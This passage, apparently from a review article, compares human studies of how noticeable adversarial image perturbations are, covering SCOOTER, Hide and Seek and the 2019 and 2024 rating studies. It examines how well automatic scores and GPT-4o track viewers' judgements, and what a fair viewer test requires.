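*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues) reached the opposite conclusion with 346 participants and six attacks. Three attacks change colours:

- SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture.
- cAdv is Bhattad and colleagues' recolouring attack.
- NCF repaints each part of a picture with colours that are common for that kind of thing.

The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use image generators to make a changed version of the photograph.

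Participants first had to pass a colour vision test and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Each person then rated 50 real photographs and 50 pictures from one attack on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They saw the pictures one at a time, without the originals. Six more pictures served as attention checks.

Most experiments look for a difference between two groups, but an experiment that finds none may just have too few participants. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data show that its average rating is within 0.2 of the average for real photographs. To choose this margin, they drew random groups of 50 participants from their first three experiments, 50 million times per attack. The average for real photographs never changed by more than about 0.2.

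| Attack | Pictures that misled the model | Altered pictures | Real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.519 | 0.587 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.155 | 0.715 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | 14% | −1.063 | 0.921 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.386 | 1.000 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 31% | −1.674 | 0.919 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92% | −1.687 | 1.029 | 2.72 |

All six attacks failed, and the smallest gap was more than five times the margin. A seventh attack, designed to work on models that the attacker can't access, also failed, with averages of −0.518 and 0.487.

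The AdvPP and ACA pictures also made people doubt the real photographs, which got lower ratings in those experiments than in the other four. Participants spent about eight seconds on each picture instead of six. Because altered pictures that are hard to spot can lower the ratings of real ones, the gap between the two ratings is more informative than the rating of the altered pictures alone.

### Why the two studies disagree about recolouring

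cAdv scored close to 0.5 in Bhattad and colleagues' study and −1.674 in *SCOOTER*. At least three differences between the studies could have contributed.

Bhattad and colleagues showed people two pictures for three seconds and then asked which was realistic. *SCOOTER* asked whether a picture had been edited and set no time limit. It told participants that filters, partial recolouring and unnatural colours all counted as modifications, and showed them examples. A photograph with a purple tint may look realistic enough beside another picture, but someone who has just read those instructions will probably mark it as modified.

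Bhattad and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier with cAdv and succeeded almost every time. *SCOOTER* used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand noise of up to 4/255, and the attack succeeded on only 31% of the photographs. A more resistant model probably forces the attack to use stronger colours. Fazlija and colleagues suggest this is one reason their pictures look worse than the examples in the original papers.

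Bhattad and colleagues drew pictures at random from ten categories and kept those that the classifier recognised. *SCOOTER* used 2,966 photographs that its model recognised with high confidence, each showing a single object. The researchers removed or cropped any with watermarks, filters or odd colours. Confidently recognised photographs are harder to attack, and unnatural colours stand out more in a clean collection. Fazlija and colleagues also suspect that the original papers selected their best examples.

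*SCOOTER*'s attacks could cause any wrong label, while Bhattad and colleagues' attacks had to cause a particular one, which usually takes a larger change to the picture. This difference should have made *SCOOTER*'s changes harder to notice.

Fazlija and colleagues argue that their results don't depend on the target model, because pictures that also misled four other classifiers looked no more altered than pictures that misled none of the four. But they made all of these pictures to attack the resistant model, so this doesn't show how recolouring aimed at an ordinary model would look. Showing Bhattad and colleagues' pictures to people under *SCOOTER*'s rules would separate the effect of the question people were asked from the effect of the pictures.

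For now, the two results concern different questions. Recolouring can go unnoticed at a quick look by someone who isn't expecting it, but people who know what to look for do notice changes strong enough to mislead a resistant model.

### Automatic scores and GPT-4o

Fazlija and colleagues also compared the ratings with automatic scores, including feature-distribution distances, which are common in research on image generators. For these, a neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers. The distance measures how much the distribution of lists for all altered pictures differs from the distribution for all real ones, without comparing any picture with its own original.

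The table orders the attacks by viewers' average rating. It shows the Fréchet distance, where lower is supposed to be better, and the rank correlation between people's ratings and TOPIQ, a score that compares each altered picture with its original. It also gives the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Attack | Viewers' rating | Fréchet distance | TOPIQ's rank correlation | GPT-4o's rating | Altered pictures GPT-4o flagged |
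|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 1,865 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 29% |
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | 1,329 | 0.46 | −0.91 | 89% |
| ACA | −1.16 | 793 | 0.14 | −0.63 | 61% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 696 | 0.27 | −1.51 | 89% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 548 | −0.06 | −1.41 | 90% |
| NCF | −1.69 | 147 | 0.13 | −1.50 | 95% |

The Fréchet distance ranked the six attacks in exactly the reverse of the viewers' order. The kernel distance agreed better with the viewers, with a rank correlation of about 0.4. Fazlija and colleagues also combined eight scores into one ranking, which they describe as almost the opposite of the viewers'. NCF, the attack that viewers spotted most easily, came first in the combined ranking.

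Part of the reversal may come from the difference in the number of pictures. NCF misled the model with about 2,700 photographs and AdvPP with 241. A small set covers fewer subjects than the whole collection, so its distance from the collection can be large even if every picture in it looks perfect.

TOPIQ matched viewers' judgements more consistently than the 14 other scores that compare a picture with its original, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. However, its rank correlation with those judgements exceeded 0.3 for only one attack. For cAdv, the highest correlation for any score was 0.169.

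These correlations are low partly because the ratings are noisy. NCF's pictures got fewer than two ratings each on average, too few for any score to match closely. But TOPIQ reached only 0.10 even for AdvPP's pictures, which got about ten ratings each. The scores also measure something different from the ratings, because they compare each picture with an original that the viewers never saw.

GPT-4o received similar instructions to the participants and rated each picture separately. It flagged about nine in ten altered pictures from four of the attacks and accepted 96% of the real photographs. But it missed most of AdvPP's pictures and rated them as probably real on average, although people tended to find them suspicious. A low rating from GPT-4o therefore suggests that an attack is visible, but a high rating doesn't show that people will miss it. Screening a whole attack this way costs at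 most about $5, compared with about £215 for a study with people.

### Noise in a perceptual colour space

Some attacks add noise to every pixel but try to hide it in colour. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) explains that distance in red, green and blue values is a poor guide to how different two colours look. The CIELAB colour space describes a colour by its lightness (L\*), its position between green and red (a\*) and its position between blue and yellow (b\*), so that equal distances correspond to more nearly equal visible differences.

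Raising the green value of a middle grey by 16 steps, for example, increases L\* by about 4.5 units. Raising blue by the same amount gives the same MSE, but increases L\* by only 0.5 and moves b\* about 9 units towards blue.

CIEDE2000 is a formula for the difference between two colours. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), people generally can't see a CIEDE2000 difference below 1, can see differences of 1 to 2 if they look closely, and notice differences of 2 to 10 at a glance. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that uses CIEDE2000 to make larger pixel changes while, according to the survey, keeping them imperceptible.

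The formula compares two colours, so researchers have to combine its results over all the pixels. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) does this with an L2 norm. Like PSNR, the total doesn't depend on where the changes are, and the thresholds for a pair of colours don't apply to it.

The most recent claim of this kind is in *Anti-I2V* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which protects photographs of people from software that turns them into videos. The method changes a\* and b\* but not L\*, then adds further noise to the coarse patterns of the picture. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues argue that PSNR and SSIM understate how good the result looks, because people notice subtle changes of colour less than these scores suggest.

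Their own measurements don't settle this. Compared with five other protection methods, theirs had the lowest SSIM (0.80) and the second-lowest PSNR (32.2 decibels), and came third on LPIPS (0.200). Their software optimised partly for LPIPS, so that score isn't independent evidence. They report no test with viewers.

The claim is plausible only for fine noise, since people see colour well enough in broader patterns. The extra coarse noise in *Anti-I2V* can also change brightness, at scales that people see well. A fair test would show people the a\* and b\* noise alone beside ordinary noise with the same PSNR, at several degrees of coarseness.

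## How closely the scores follow viewers across many attacks

In three studies that each compared many scores, PSNR's rank correlation with viewers' judgments was 0.96, 0.89 and, in part of the third, only 0.48. PSNR is a fixed formula, so the differences must come from the pictures, the viewers' task or how the researchers combined the results. Any high correlation that a paper cites in support of its preferred score also depends on these factors.

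### The three studies

In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) altered 12 ImageNet photographs with six attacks at five strengths each, making 360 pictures. All six attacks, including FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner method, add noise calculated from the model's gradient. Eighteen people in a laboratory saw each picture beside its original and graded the damage on the five-grade impairment scale. The researchers compared the mean opinion scores with 15 fidelity scores and three pixel norms.

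In *Hide and Seek* (2022), Zeyan Liu and colleagues tested 24 scores on 20 attacks, some in more than one setting, which made 23 in all. Half of the attacks were backdoors, whose marks included patches, a photo filter and a slight warp. Computer science students returned 1,526 questionnaires with 30,369 answers, under three conditions:

- **Original shown.** People saw the original and the altered picture side by side and said whether they looked identical.
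- **Examples shown.** People saw three untouched pictures from the same collection, then judged whether other single pictures looked suspicious.
- **Nothing shown.** People judged single pictures without any reference.

The largest set of ratings comes from the December 2024 stealthiness study by Hangcheng Liu and colleagues. They altered 400 photographs with 12 attacks, mostly at several strengths, and kept the 10,586 altered images that misled a classifier. Sixty people rated these images beside the originals, with 15 people rating each one.

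The table gives the rank correlations without their signs, which only show which way each scale runs.

| Score | 6 attacks, 2019 | 12 attacks, 2024 | 23 settings, 2022: original shown | 2022: examples shown | 2022: nothing shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.885 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| L2 | 0.958 | 0.885 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.827 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| L-infinity | 0.645 | 0.657 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
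| MAD | 0.973 | 0.868 | – | – | – |
| LPIPS | – | – | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

MAD, short for "most apparent distortion", uses one calculation for faint damage and another for obvious damage. It did best in the 2019 study but fell behind PSNR in the 2024 study. There, GMSD, which compares edges, was narrowly ahead of PSNR at 0.889.

Fezza and colleagues conclude that fidelity scores should replace pixel norms. Their results support this for L-infinity, which did worst of all 18 measures. But L2 tied with PSNR, as it must for pictures of the same size, and did better than every other fidelity score except MAD.

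The viewing conditions don't explain the gap between the two laboratory studies. In 2019, people sat seven picture heights from a 299-pixel picture, and in 2024 they sat four heights from a 512-pixel one. Both setups give about 36 pixels per degree of visual angle, so grain of the same pixel size looked about the same size in both studies.

### The mix of attacks

The six attacks in the 2019 set all produce similar grain, at strengths from invisible to very annoying. Viewers were mostly judging the amount of grain, so almost any score that increases with the amount of noise will correlate well with their ratings. The correlations are lower for the 2024 set, which adds isolated bright pixels, tinted squares and artefacts from image generators. *Hide and Seek* also includes patches and filters.

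How well L-infinity tracks detection depends heavily on the mix of attacks. When viewers were shown examples, its correlation with detection was 0.54 over all 23 settings but only 0.05 among the 12 that add noise. Over the full set, L-infinity separates patches, which contain very large changes, from faint noise. Most of the noise attacks share a budget of 8 steps, so L-infinity can't separate them from one another, and it ranks the exceptions poorly. For example, the Carlini-Wagner noise has a larger maximum change than FGSM's, yet people spotted it in only 23.3% of pairs, against an average of 62.0% for noise-based evasion attacks.

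The correlation between L0, the number of values changed, and detections was 0.74 among the noise attacks but −0.35 over all 23 settings, because patches change few values and almost everyone sees them. With so few settings, the −0.35 could be due to chance, but the strong positive correlation found among the noise attacks clearly does not hold across all the settings.

PSNR and LPIPS did well within the noise group, at 0.80 and 0.81, but comparisons between groups are less reliable. For example, SSIM was 0.874 for one square patch and slightly lower, 0.864 and 0.868, for two backdoors that cover the picture with noise. But people spotted the patch in 98.9% of pairs, while 70% to 80% of people noticed the noise-based backdoors.

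Zeyan Liu and colleagues found that the scores showed nearly the same pattern on all six image collections, but viewers' answers differed. People flagged most attacks on computer-made digits with clean backgrounds and missed more noise in complex ImageNet photographs. Display size may have added to the difference. The questionnaires enlarged the smallest pictures fourfold, which makes their grain four times as coarse, and shrank the ImageNet ones slightly. A score calculated from the original files doesn't reflect either change.

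### With and without the original

Taking the original away changed the results for some attacks far more than for others.

| | Original shown | Examples shown | Nothing shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch | 98.9% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Photo filter | 98.6% | 33–39% | 33–39% |
| Slight warp | 28.5% | 17.8% | 32.6% |
| All attacks | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Untouched pictures flagged by mistake | 5.2% | 12.5% | 23.7% |
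| All attacks, corrected for false alarms | 75% | 57% | 58% |

Patches as a group hardly benefited either. People detected them in 92.7% of answers with the original and 89.0% with examples. The photo filter, which imitates one from Instagram, is obvious beside the original, but most people accepted it on its own because many ordinary photographs have filters. PSNR can't reflect this difference because it is the same whether or not the viewer has the original. The filter's average PSNR was 12.6 decibels, the lowest of any attack.

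Attacks like this account for much of the drop in PSNR's correlation from 0.82 to 0.48 and in LPIPS's from 0.78 to 0.59. Among the noise attacks alone, PSNR still reached 0.75 when viewers did not see the original. Noise usually looks like damage even to someone who has never seen the clean picture, so hiding the original changes the ranking of these attacks much less.

Detection rose from 62.2% to 67.9% when people had no examples for reference, although Zeyan Liu and colleagues had expected this group to do worst. They reject the claim that altered pictures easily escape people who don't know the collection. But mistakes on untouched pictures also nearly doubled. After correcting for these mistakes, as in the last row of the table, the difference almost vanishes, because people without examples had mainly become more suspicious.

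The correction is rough because it uses averages over very different image collections. People flagged 48.8% of the untouched pictures in MNIST-M, a set of digits on patterned backgrounds, but fewer than 5.5% of those in ImageNet. Using one false-alarm rate for such a mixture can overcorrect some attacks and undercorrect others.

### How a high correlation hides errors

A score can order pictures almost perfectly overall and still be wrong every time it compares two kinds of noise. Suppose an attacker can choose between fine grain and a patchwork of blocks, and viewers rate both at five strengths, with 5 meaning invisible:

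| Strength | PSNR, grain | PSNR, blocks | Rating, grain | Rating, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 48 | 49 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 43 | 44 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 38 | 39 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 33 | 34 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 (strongest) | 28 | 29 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

At all five strengths, the blocks have the higher PSNR but viewers prefer the grain, so an attacker who chose by PSNR would pick the wrong pattern every time. Each of the ten pictures is only one place out of order, though, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 10 / (10 × 99) = 0.94. It is this high because the strengths cover a wide range. With only strengths 2 and 3, the correlation is 0.6, and at a single strength it is −1.

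Such reversals occur in real data. In the 2024 set, viewers rated the warped picture above one with FGSM noise (0.58 against 0.33), although the warped picture had a lower PSNR (27.36 against 28.35 decibels). On that study's scale, 0.58 is near the top of "slightly annoying" and 0.33 is "annoying". The set could still contain many more pairs like this, even though PSNR's overall correlation with viewers' ratings is 0.885.

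Averaging can hide errors in a similar way. Suppose three attacks each alter a picture of sky and a picture of gravel, with PSNRs of 40, 36 and 32 respectively. Viewers rate the sky pictures 3, 2 and 1, and the gravel pictures 5, 4 and 3. The average ratings for the attacks are 4, 3 and 2, which match the PSNR ranking perfectly. Over the six pictures, however, the rank correlation is only 0.61, because PSNR is the same for sky and gravel under each attack.

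*Hide and Seek* correlated averages, using one mean score and one detection rate per setting. The two laboratory studies correlated individual pictures, where high correlations are harder to reach, so the gap between their correlations and those in *Hide and Seek* probably understates the effect of the wider mix of attacks. The 0.94 correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues report for LPIPS also comes from averages over groups of pictures, whereas correlations for single pictures in *SCOOTER* rarely passed 0.3.

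The correlation of 0.48 is also uncertain because it comes from only 23 settings. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.75.

Papers also differ in the kind of correlation they use. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal surveyed people and found that L2 and other scores aren't linearly related to visibility. A curve can convert one scale to another, so this matters less than putting attacks in the wrong order, which no curve can correct. In the 2024 set, L2 and PSNR have the same rank correlation, but their linear correlations are 0.741 and 0.879 because PSNR's decibel scale spaces the values differently. Rank correlation is therefore more useful for choosing between attacks.

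### Do amplified difference maps favour pixel scores?

The five-grade scale puts everything people can't see into a single top grade. Hangcheng Liu and colleagues wanted finer distinctions there, so they had people rate in two steps. People first looked at the original and the altered picture for five seconds. If they saw a difference, they rated how annoying it was, from 0 to just under 80. If they didn't, they opened a grey map of the differences, which the software amplified 5, 10, 15 and then 20 times. A perturbation that showed up at 5 times scored 80, one that needed 20 times scored 95, and one that was still invisible at 20 times scored 100.

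Above 80, the rating therefore depends on the size of the pixel changes and not on the photograph. A change of 2 steps at every pixel gives the same map on gravel as on sky, although gravel hides the change much better. This should make PSNR and L2 follow the ratings more closely, and scores that allow for texture less closely.

The maps probably gave PSNR only limited help. They weight green about five times as heavily as blue, which PSNR doesn't do. They also show people where the differences are, so a small patch of strong noise should become visible at a lower setting than evenly spread noise with the same PSNR. Most of the pictures in the top range came from the Carlini-Wagner attack and the weakest FGSM setting. The existing scores also had trouble with pictures rated below 80, which involved no maps. Fezza and colleagues used no maps and found an even higher correlation for PSNR. The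 maps may have widened PSNR's lead for faint noise, but they can't be the main reason for its good results.

A more direct check would correlate the scores with the result of the first step alone, the share of people who saw a difference within five seconds. That share is also closer to what an attacker wants to know, because ratings of 85 and 95 both mean that people missed the change.

The study's method of cleaning its ratings also calls for caution. It discarded any rating more than 1.96 · σ/√15 from the mean, where σ is the standard deviation of the 15 ratings. This cutoff is the margin of error of the mean, which is only about half a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the rule would discard about six in ten of them. The average of the rest is probably close to the middle rating, but it does not show how much people disagreed. The margins reported in the study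 imply that the standard deviation was mostly between 0.08 and 0.18, on a scale where each grade is 0.2 wide.

### A predictor trained on the ratings

Hangcheng Liu and colleagues used their ratings to train a program, A2SM, that predicts how viewers would rate an altered picture. One neural network extracts features of the whole scene from both the original and the altered picture, and another extracts features of local detail. A2SM then compares the two pictures' features, giving more weight to places where the change is strong or the original content is important. It predicts a rating for each small area and takes a weighted average of those ratings.

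On photographs not used to train it, A2SM had a rank correlation of 0.978 with viewers' ratings, compared with 0.885 for PSNR, 0.827 for SSIM and 0.657 for L-infinity. Its scores were 0.55 for the warped picture and 0.32 for the FGSM picture, close to the viewers' 0.58 and 0.33.

Most of the gain comes from training on adversarial pictures. A2SM still reached 0.970 without its two modules for weighting parts of the picture. AHIQ, an older learned score, reached 0.457 with its published settings and 0.972 after training on the new ratings. When trained on TID2013, an older collection of blurred, compressed and noisy photographs, A2SM scored 0.875 on adversarial pictures, slightly below PSNR.

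The test photographs were new to A2SM, but the 12 attacks and the target classifier were the same as in training. The 0.978 therefore shows how well it predicts ratings for familiar attacks. A newer attack might leave a pattern that none of the training pictures contained. Hangcheng Liu and colleagues argue that the choice of classifier matters less, because the attack method influences the pattern much more.

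A2SM, like the classifiers, can be fooled by adversarial noise. The researchers took pictures that already had FGSM noise and added a second, much fainter layer, about one step per value, calculated to push the predicted rating towards 1.

| First layer of noise (steps) | Average rise in predicted rating | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.090 | 0.167 |
| 2.6 | 0.183 | 0.297 |
| 5.1 | 0.197 | 0.269 |
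| 10.2 | 0.165 | 0.251 |
| 20.4 | 0.089 | 0.154 |

The second layer hardly changed how the more visibly damaged pictures looked, but a 0.2 rise in the score moves a picture up a grade, for example from "annoying" to "slightly annoying". The researchers therefore advise using A2SM only to judge finished attacks, never as a target while making them.

### Reporting several scores at once

Some papers from 2026 report several scores along with reference values for comparison. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* reports an average LPIPS of 0.067 and an SSIM of 0.892 for its noise. For comparison, it gives an LPIPS of 0.006 for resaving the picture as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for trimming two pixels and resizing, both harmless edits. These values give a sense of scale, but noise may be easier to see than a crop with the same LPIPS, so the comparison with the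 crop could make the noise seem less visible than it is.

A single average also doesn't show how much pictures differ. In *RAID*, the LPIPS distance at a budget of 8/255 averaged 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so some pictures were far more distorted than others under the same limit.

The October 2026 paper *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* reports nine scores. Six compare the altered picture with its original, two judge the altered picture alone, and one compares sets of pictures. The results for two of its attacks, PGD and the much stronger OPS, show why one score isn't enough. Both attacks had a budget of 16/255. For LPIPS, NIQE and the Fréchet distance, lower is better.

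| Attack | Success rate | PSNR | LPIPS | NIQE | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32% | 28.6 | 0.155 | 8.29 | 41 |
| OPS | 96% | 26.2 | 0.293 | 6.75 | 143 |

OPS scores better than PGD on NIQE, which estimates naturalness without using the original image, but worse on the other three metrics. Reporting only NIQE could therefore make OPS look less visible than PGD.

The comparison also favors PGD, which looks cleaner partly because it rarely succeeds. The paper therefore varies the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and compares attacks at budgets where they succeed equally often. MI-FGSM needed a budget of 22/255 to succeed about half the time, while the stronger MDCSMEF attack needed only 6/255. At the same success rate, stronger attacks generally had better scores.

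The paper's own method reduces the number of values that reach the limit, and it improved LPIPS by 17% on average. But for each attack, the researchers chose the main setting that gave the best visibility scores on the same 1,000 pictures they used for the reported results. That makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would on new pictures. The researchers acknowledge that none of the nine scores equals human perception and name studies with people as the next step.

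The nine scores are also not independent of one another. In *Hide and Seek*, PSNR's rank correlation with MSE was −0.92 and SSIM's was −0.86, so an attack that lowers the squared error will usually improve all three. Cases where the scores disagree, as they did for the colour changes of Vu and colleagues, are more informative, but only viewers' judgements can show which scores are right.

### What a fair viewer test needs

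A test of what viewers notice must first include untouched pictures, because people flag some of those too. Zhao and colleagues showed people 25 altered and 25 untouched pictures in random order. People flagged 42% of the altered pictures at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. If they had also flagged 20% of the untouched pictures at both budgets, that would mean they saw the noise in about 28% and 9% of the altered ones. They actually flagged more untouched pictures at the lower budget, so the share of altered pictures in which they saw the noise fell by more than the raw figures suggest.

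A study also needs proof that its participants are paying attention. Zeyan Liu and colleagues first paid for 200 questionnaires on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each contained two identical pairs and two pairs of completely different pictures, and workers called about half of each kind different. The researchers then switched to students. Laidlaw and colleagues had few false alarms from workers on the same marketplace, so paid online workers can give good answers, but without such checks researchers can't tell whether they did.

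The accuracy cut-off for excluding careless participants has to suit the pictures. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) found that people recognised only 85% of untouched CIFAR-10 pictures, which are tiny and blurry. A 90% cut-off would have excluded attentive people, so the study used 55%. No one saw the same photograph at two perturbation strengths, so participants could not compare versions from memory.

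The third requirement is a control with random noise of the same size. Without it, researchers who find that people can see the adversarial noise can't tell whether people reacted to its pattern or would have noticed any noise that strong. For each picture, Borji drew random values from a bell curve, scaled them to match the L2 norm of the adversarial perturbation, added them to the picture and clipped the result to the valid range. Clipping can shrink the noise a little, so its size needs checking again.

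This experiment tested whether people could recognise what was in heavily altered pictures, not whether they noticed faint noise, but the random-noise control works the same way in both kinds of test. At one medium strength, people recognised 63% of the pictures with adversarial noise and 50% of those with random noise. Only five people took part, and the 63% comes from 19 answers, so the difference could easily be chance. A study would need about 230 independent answers for each kind of noise to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

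Random noise matches the adversarial noise in L2 but not in L0 or L-infinity. Shuffling the adversarial perturbation's values among the pixels would match all the norms, except where clipping changes the values. An experiment could show people the image with adversarial noise, the image with shuffled noise and the untouched picture, with the original beside them for one group and without it for another. This would separate the effect of the noise's pattern from the effect of its size. If people noticed the shuffled noise as often as the adversarial noise, the arrangement wouldn't matter for that attack, and PSNR would be good enough to compare the attack at different strengths.
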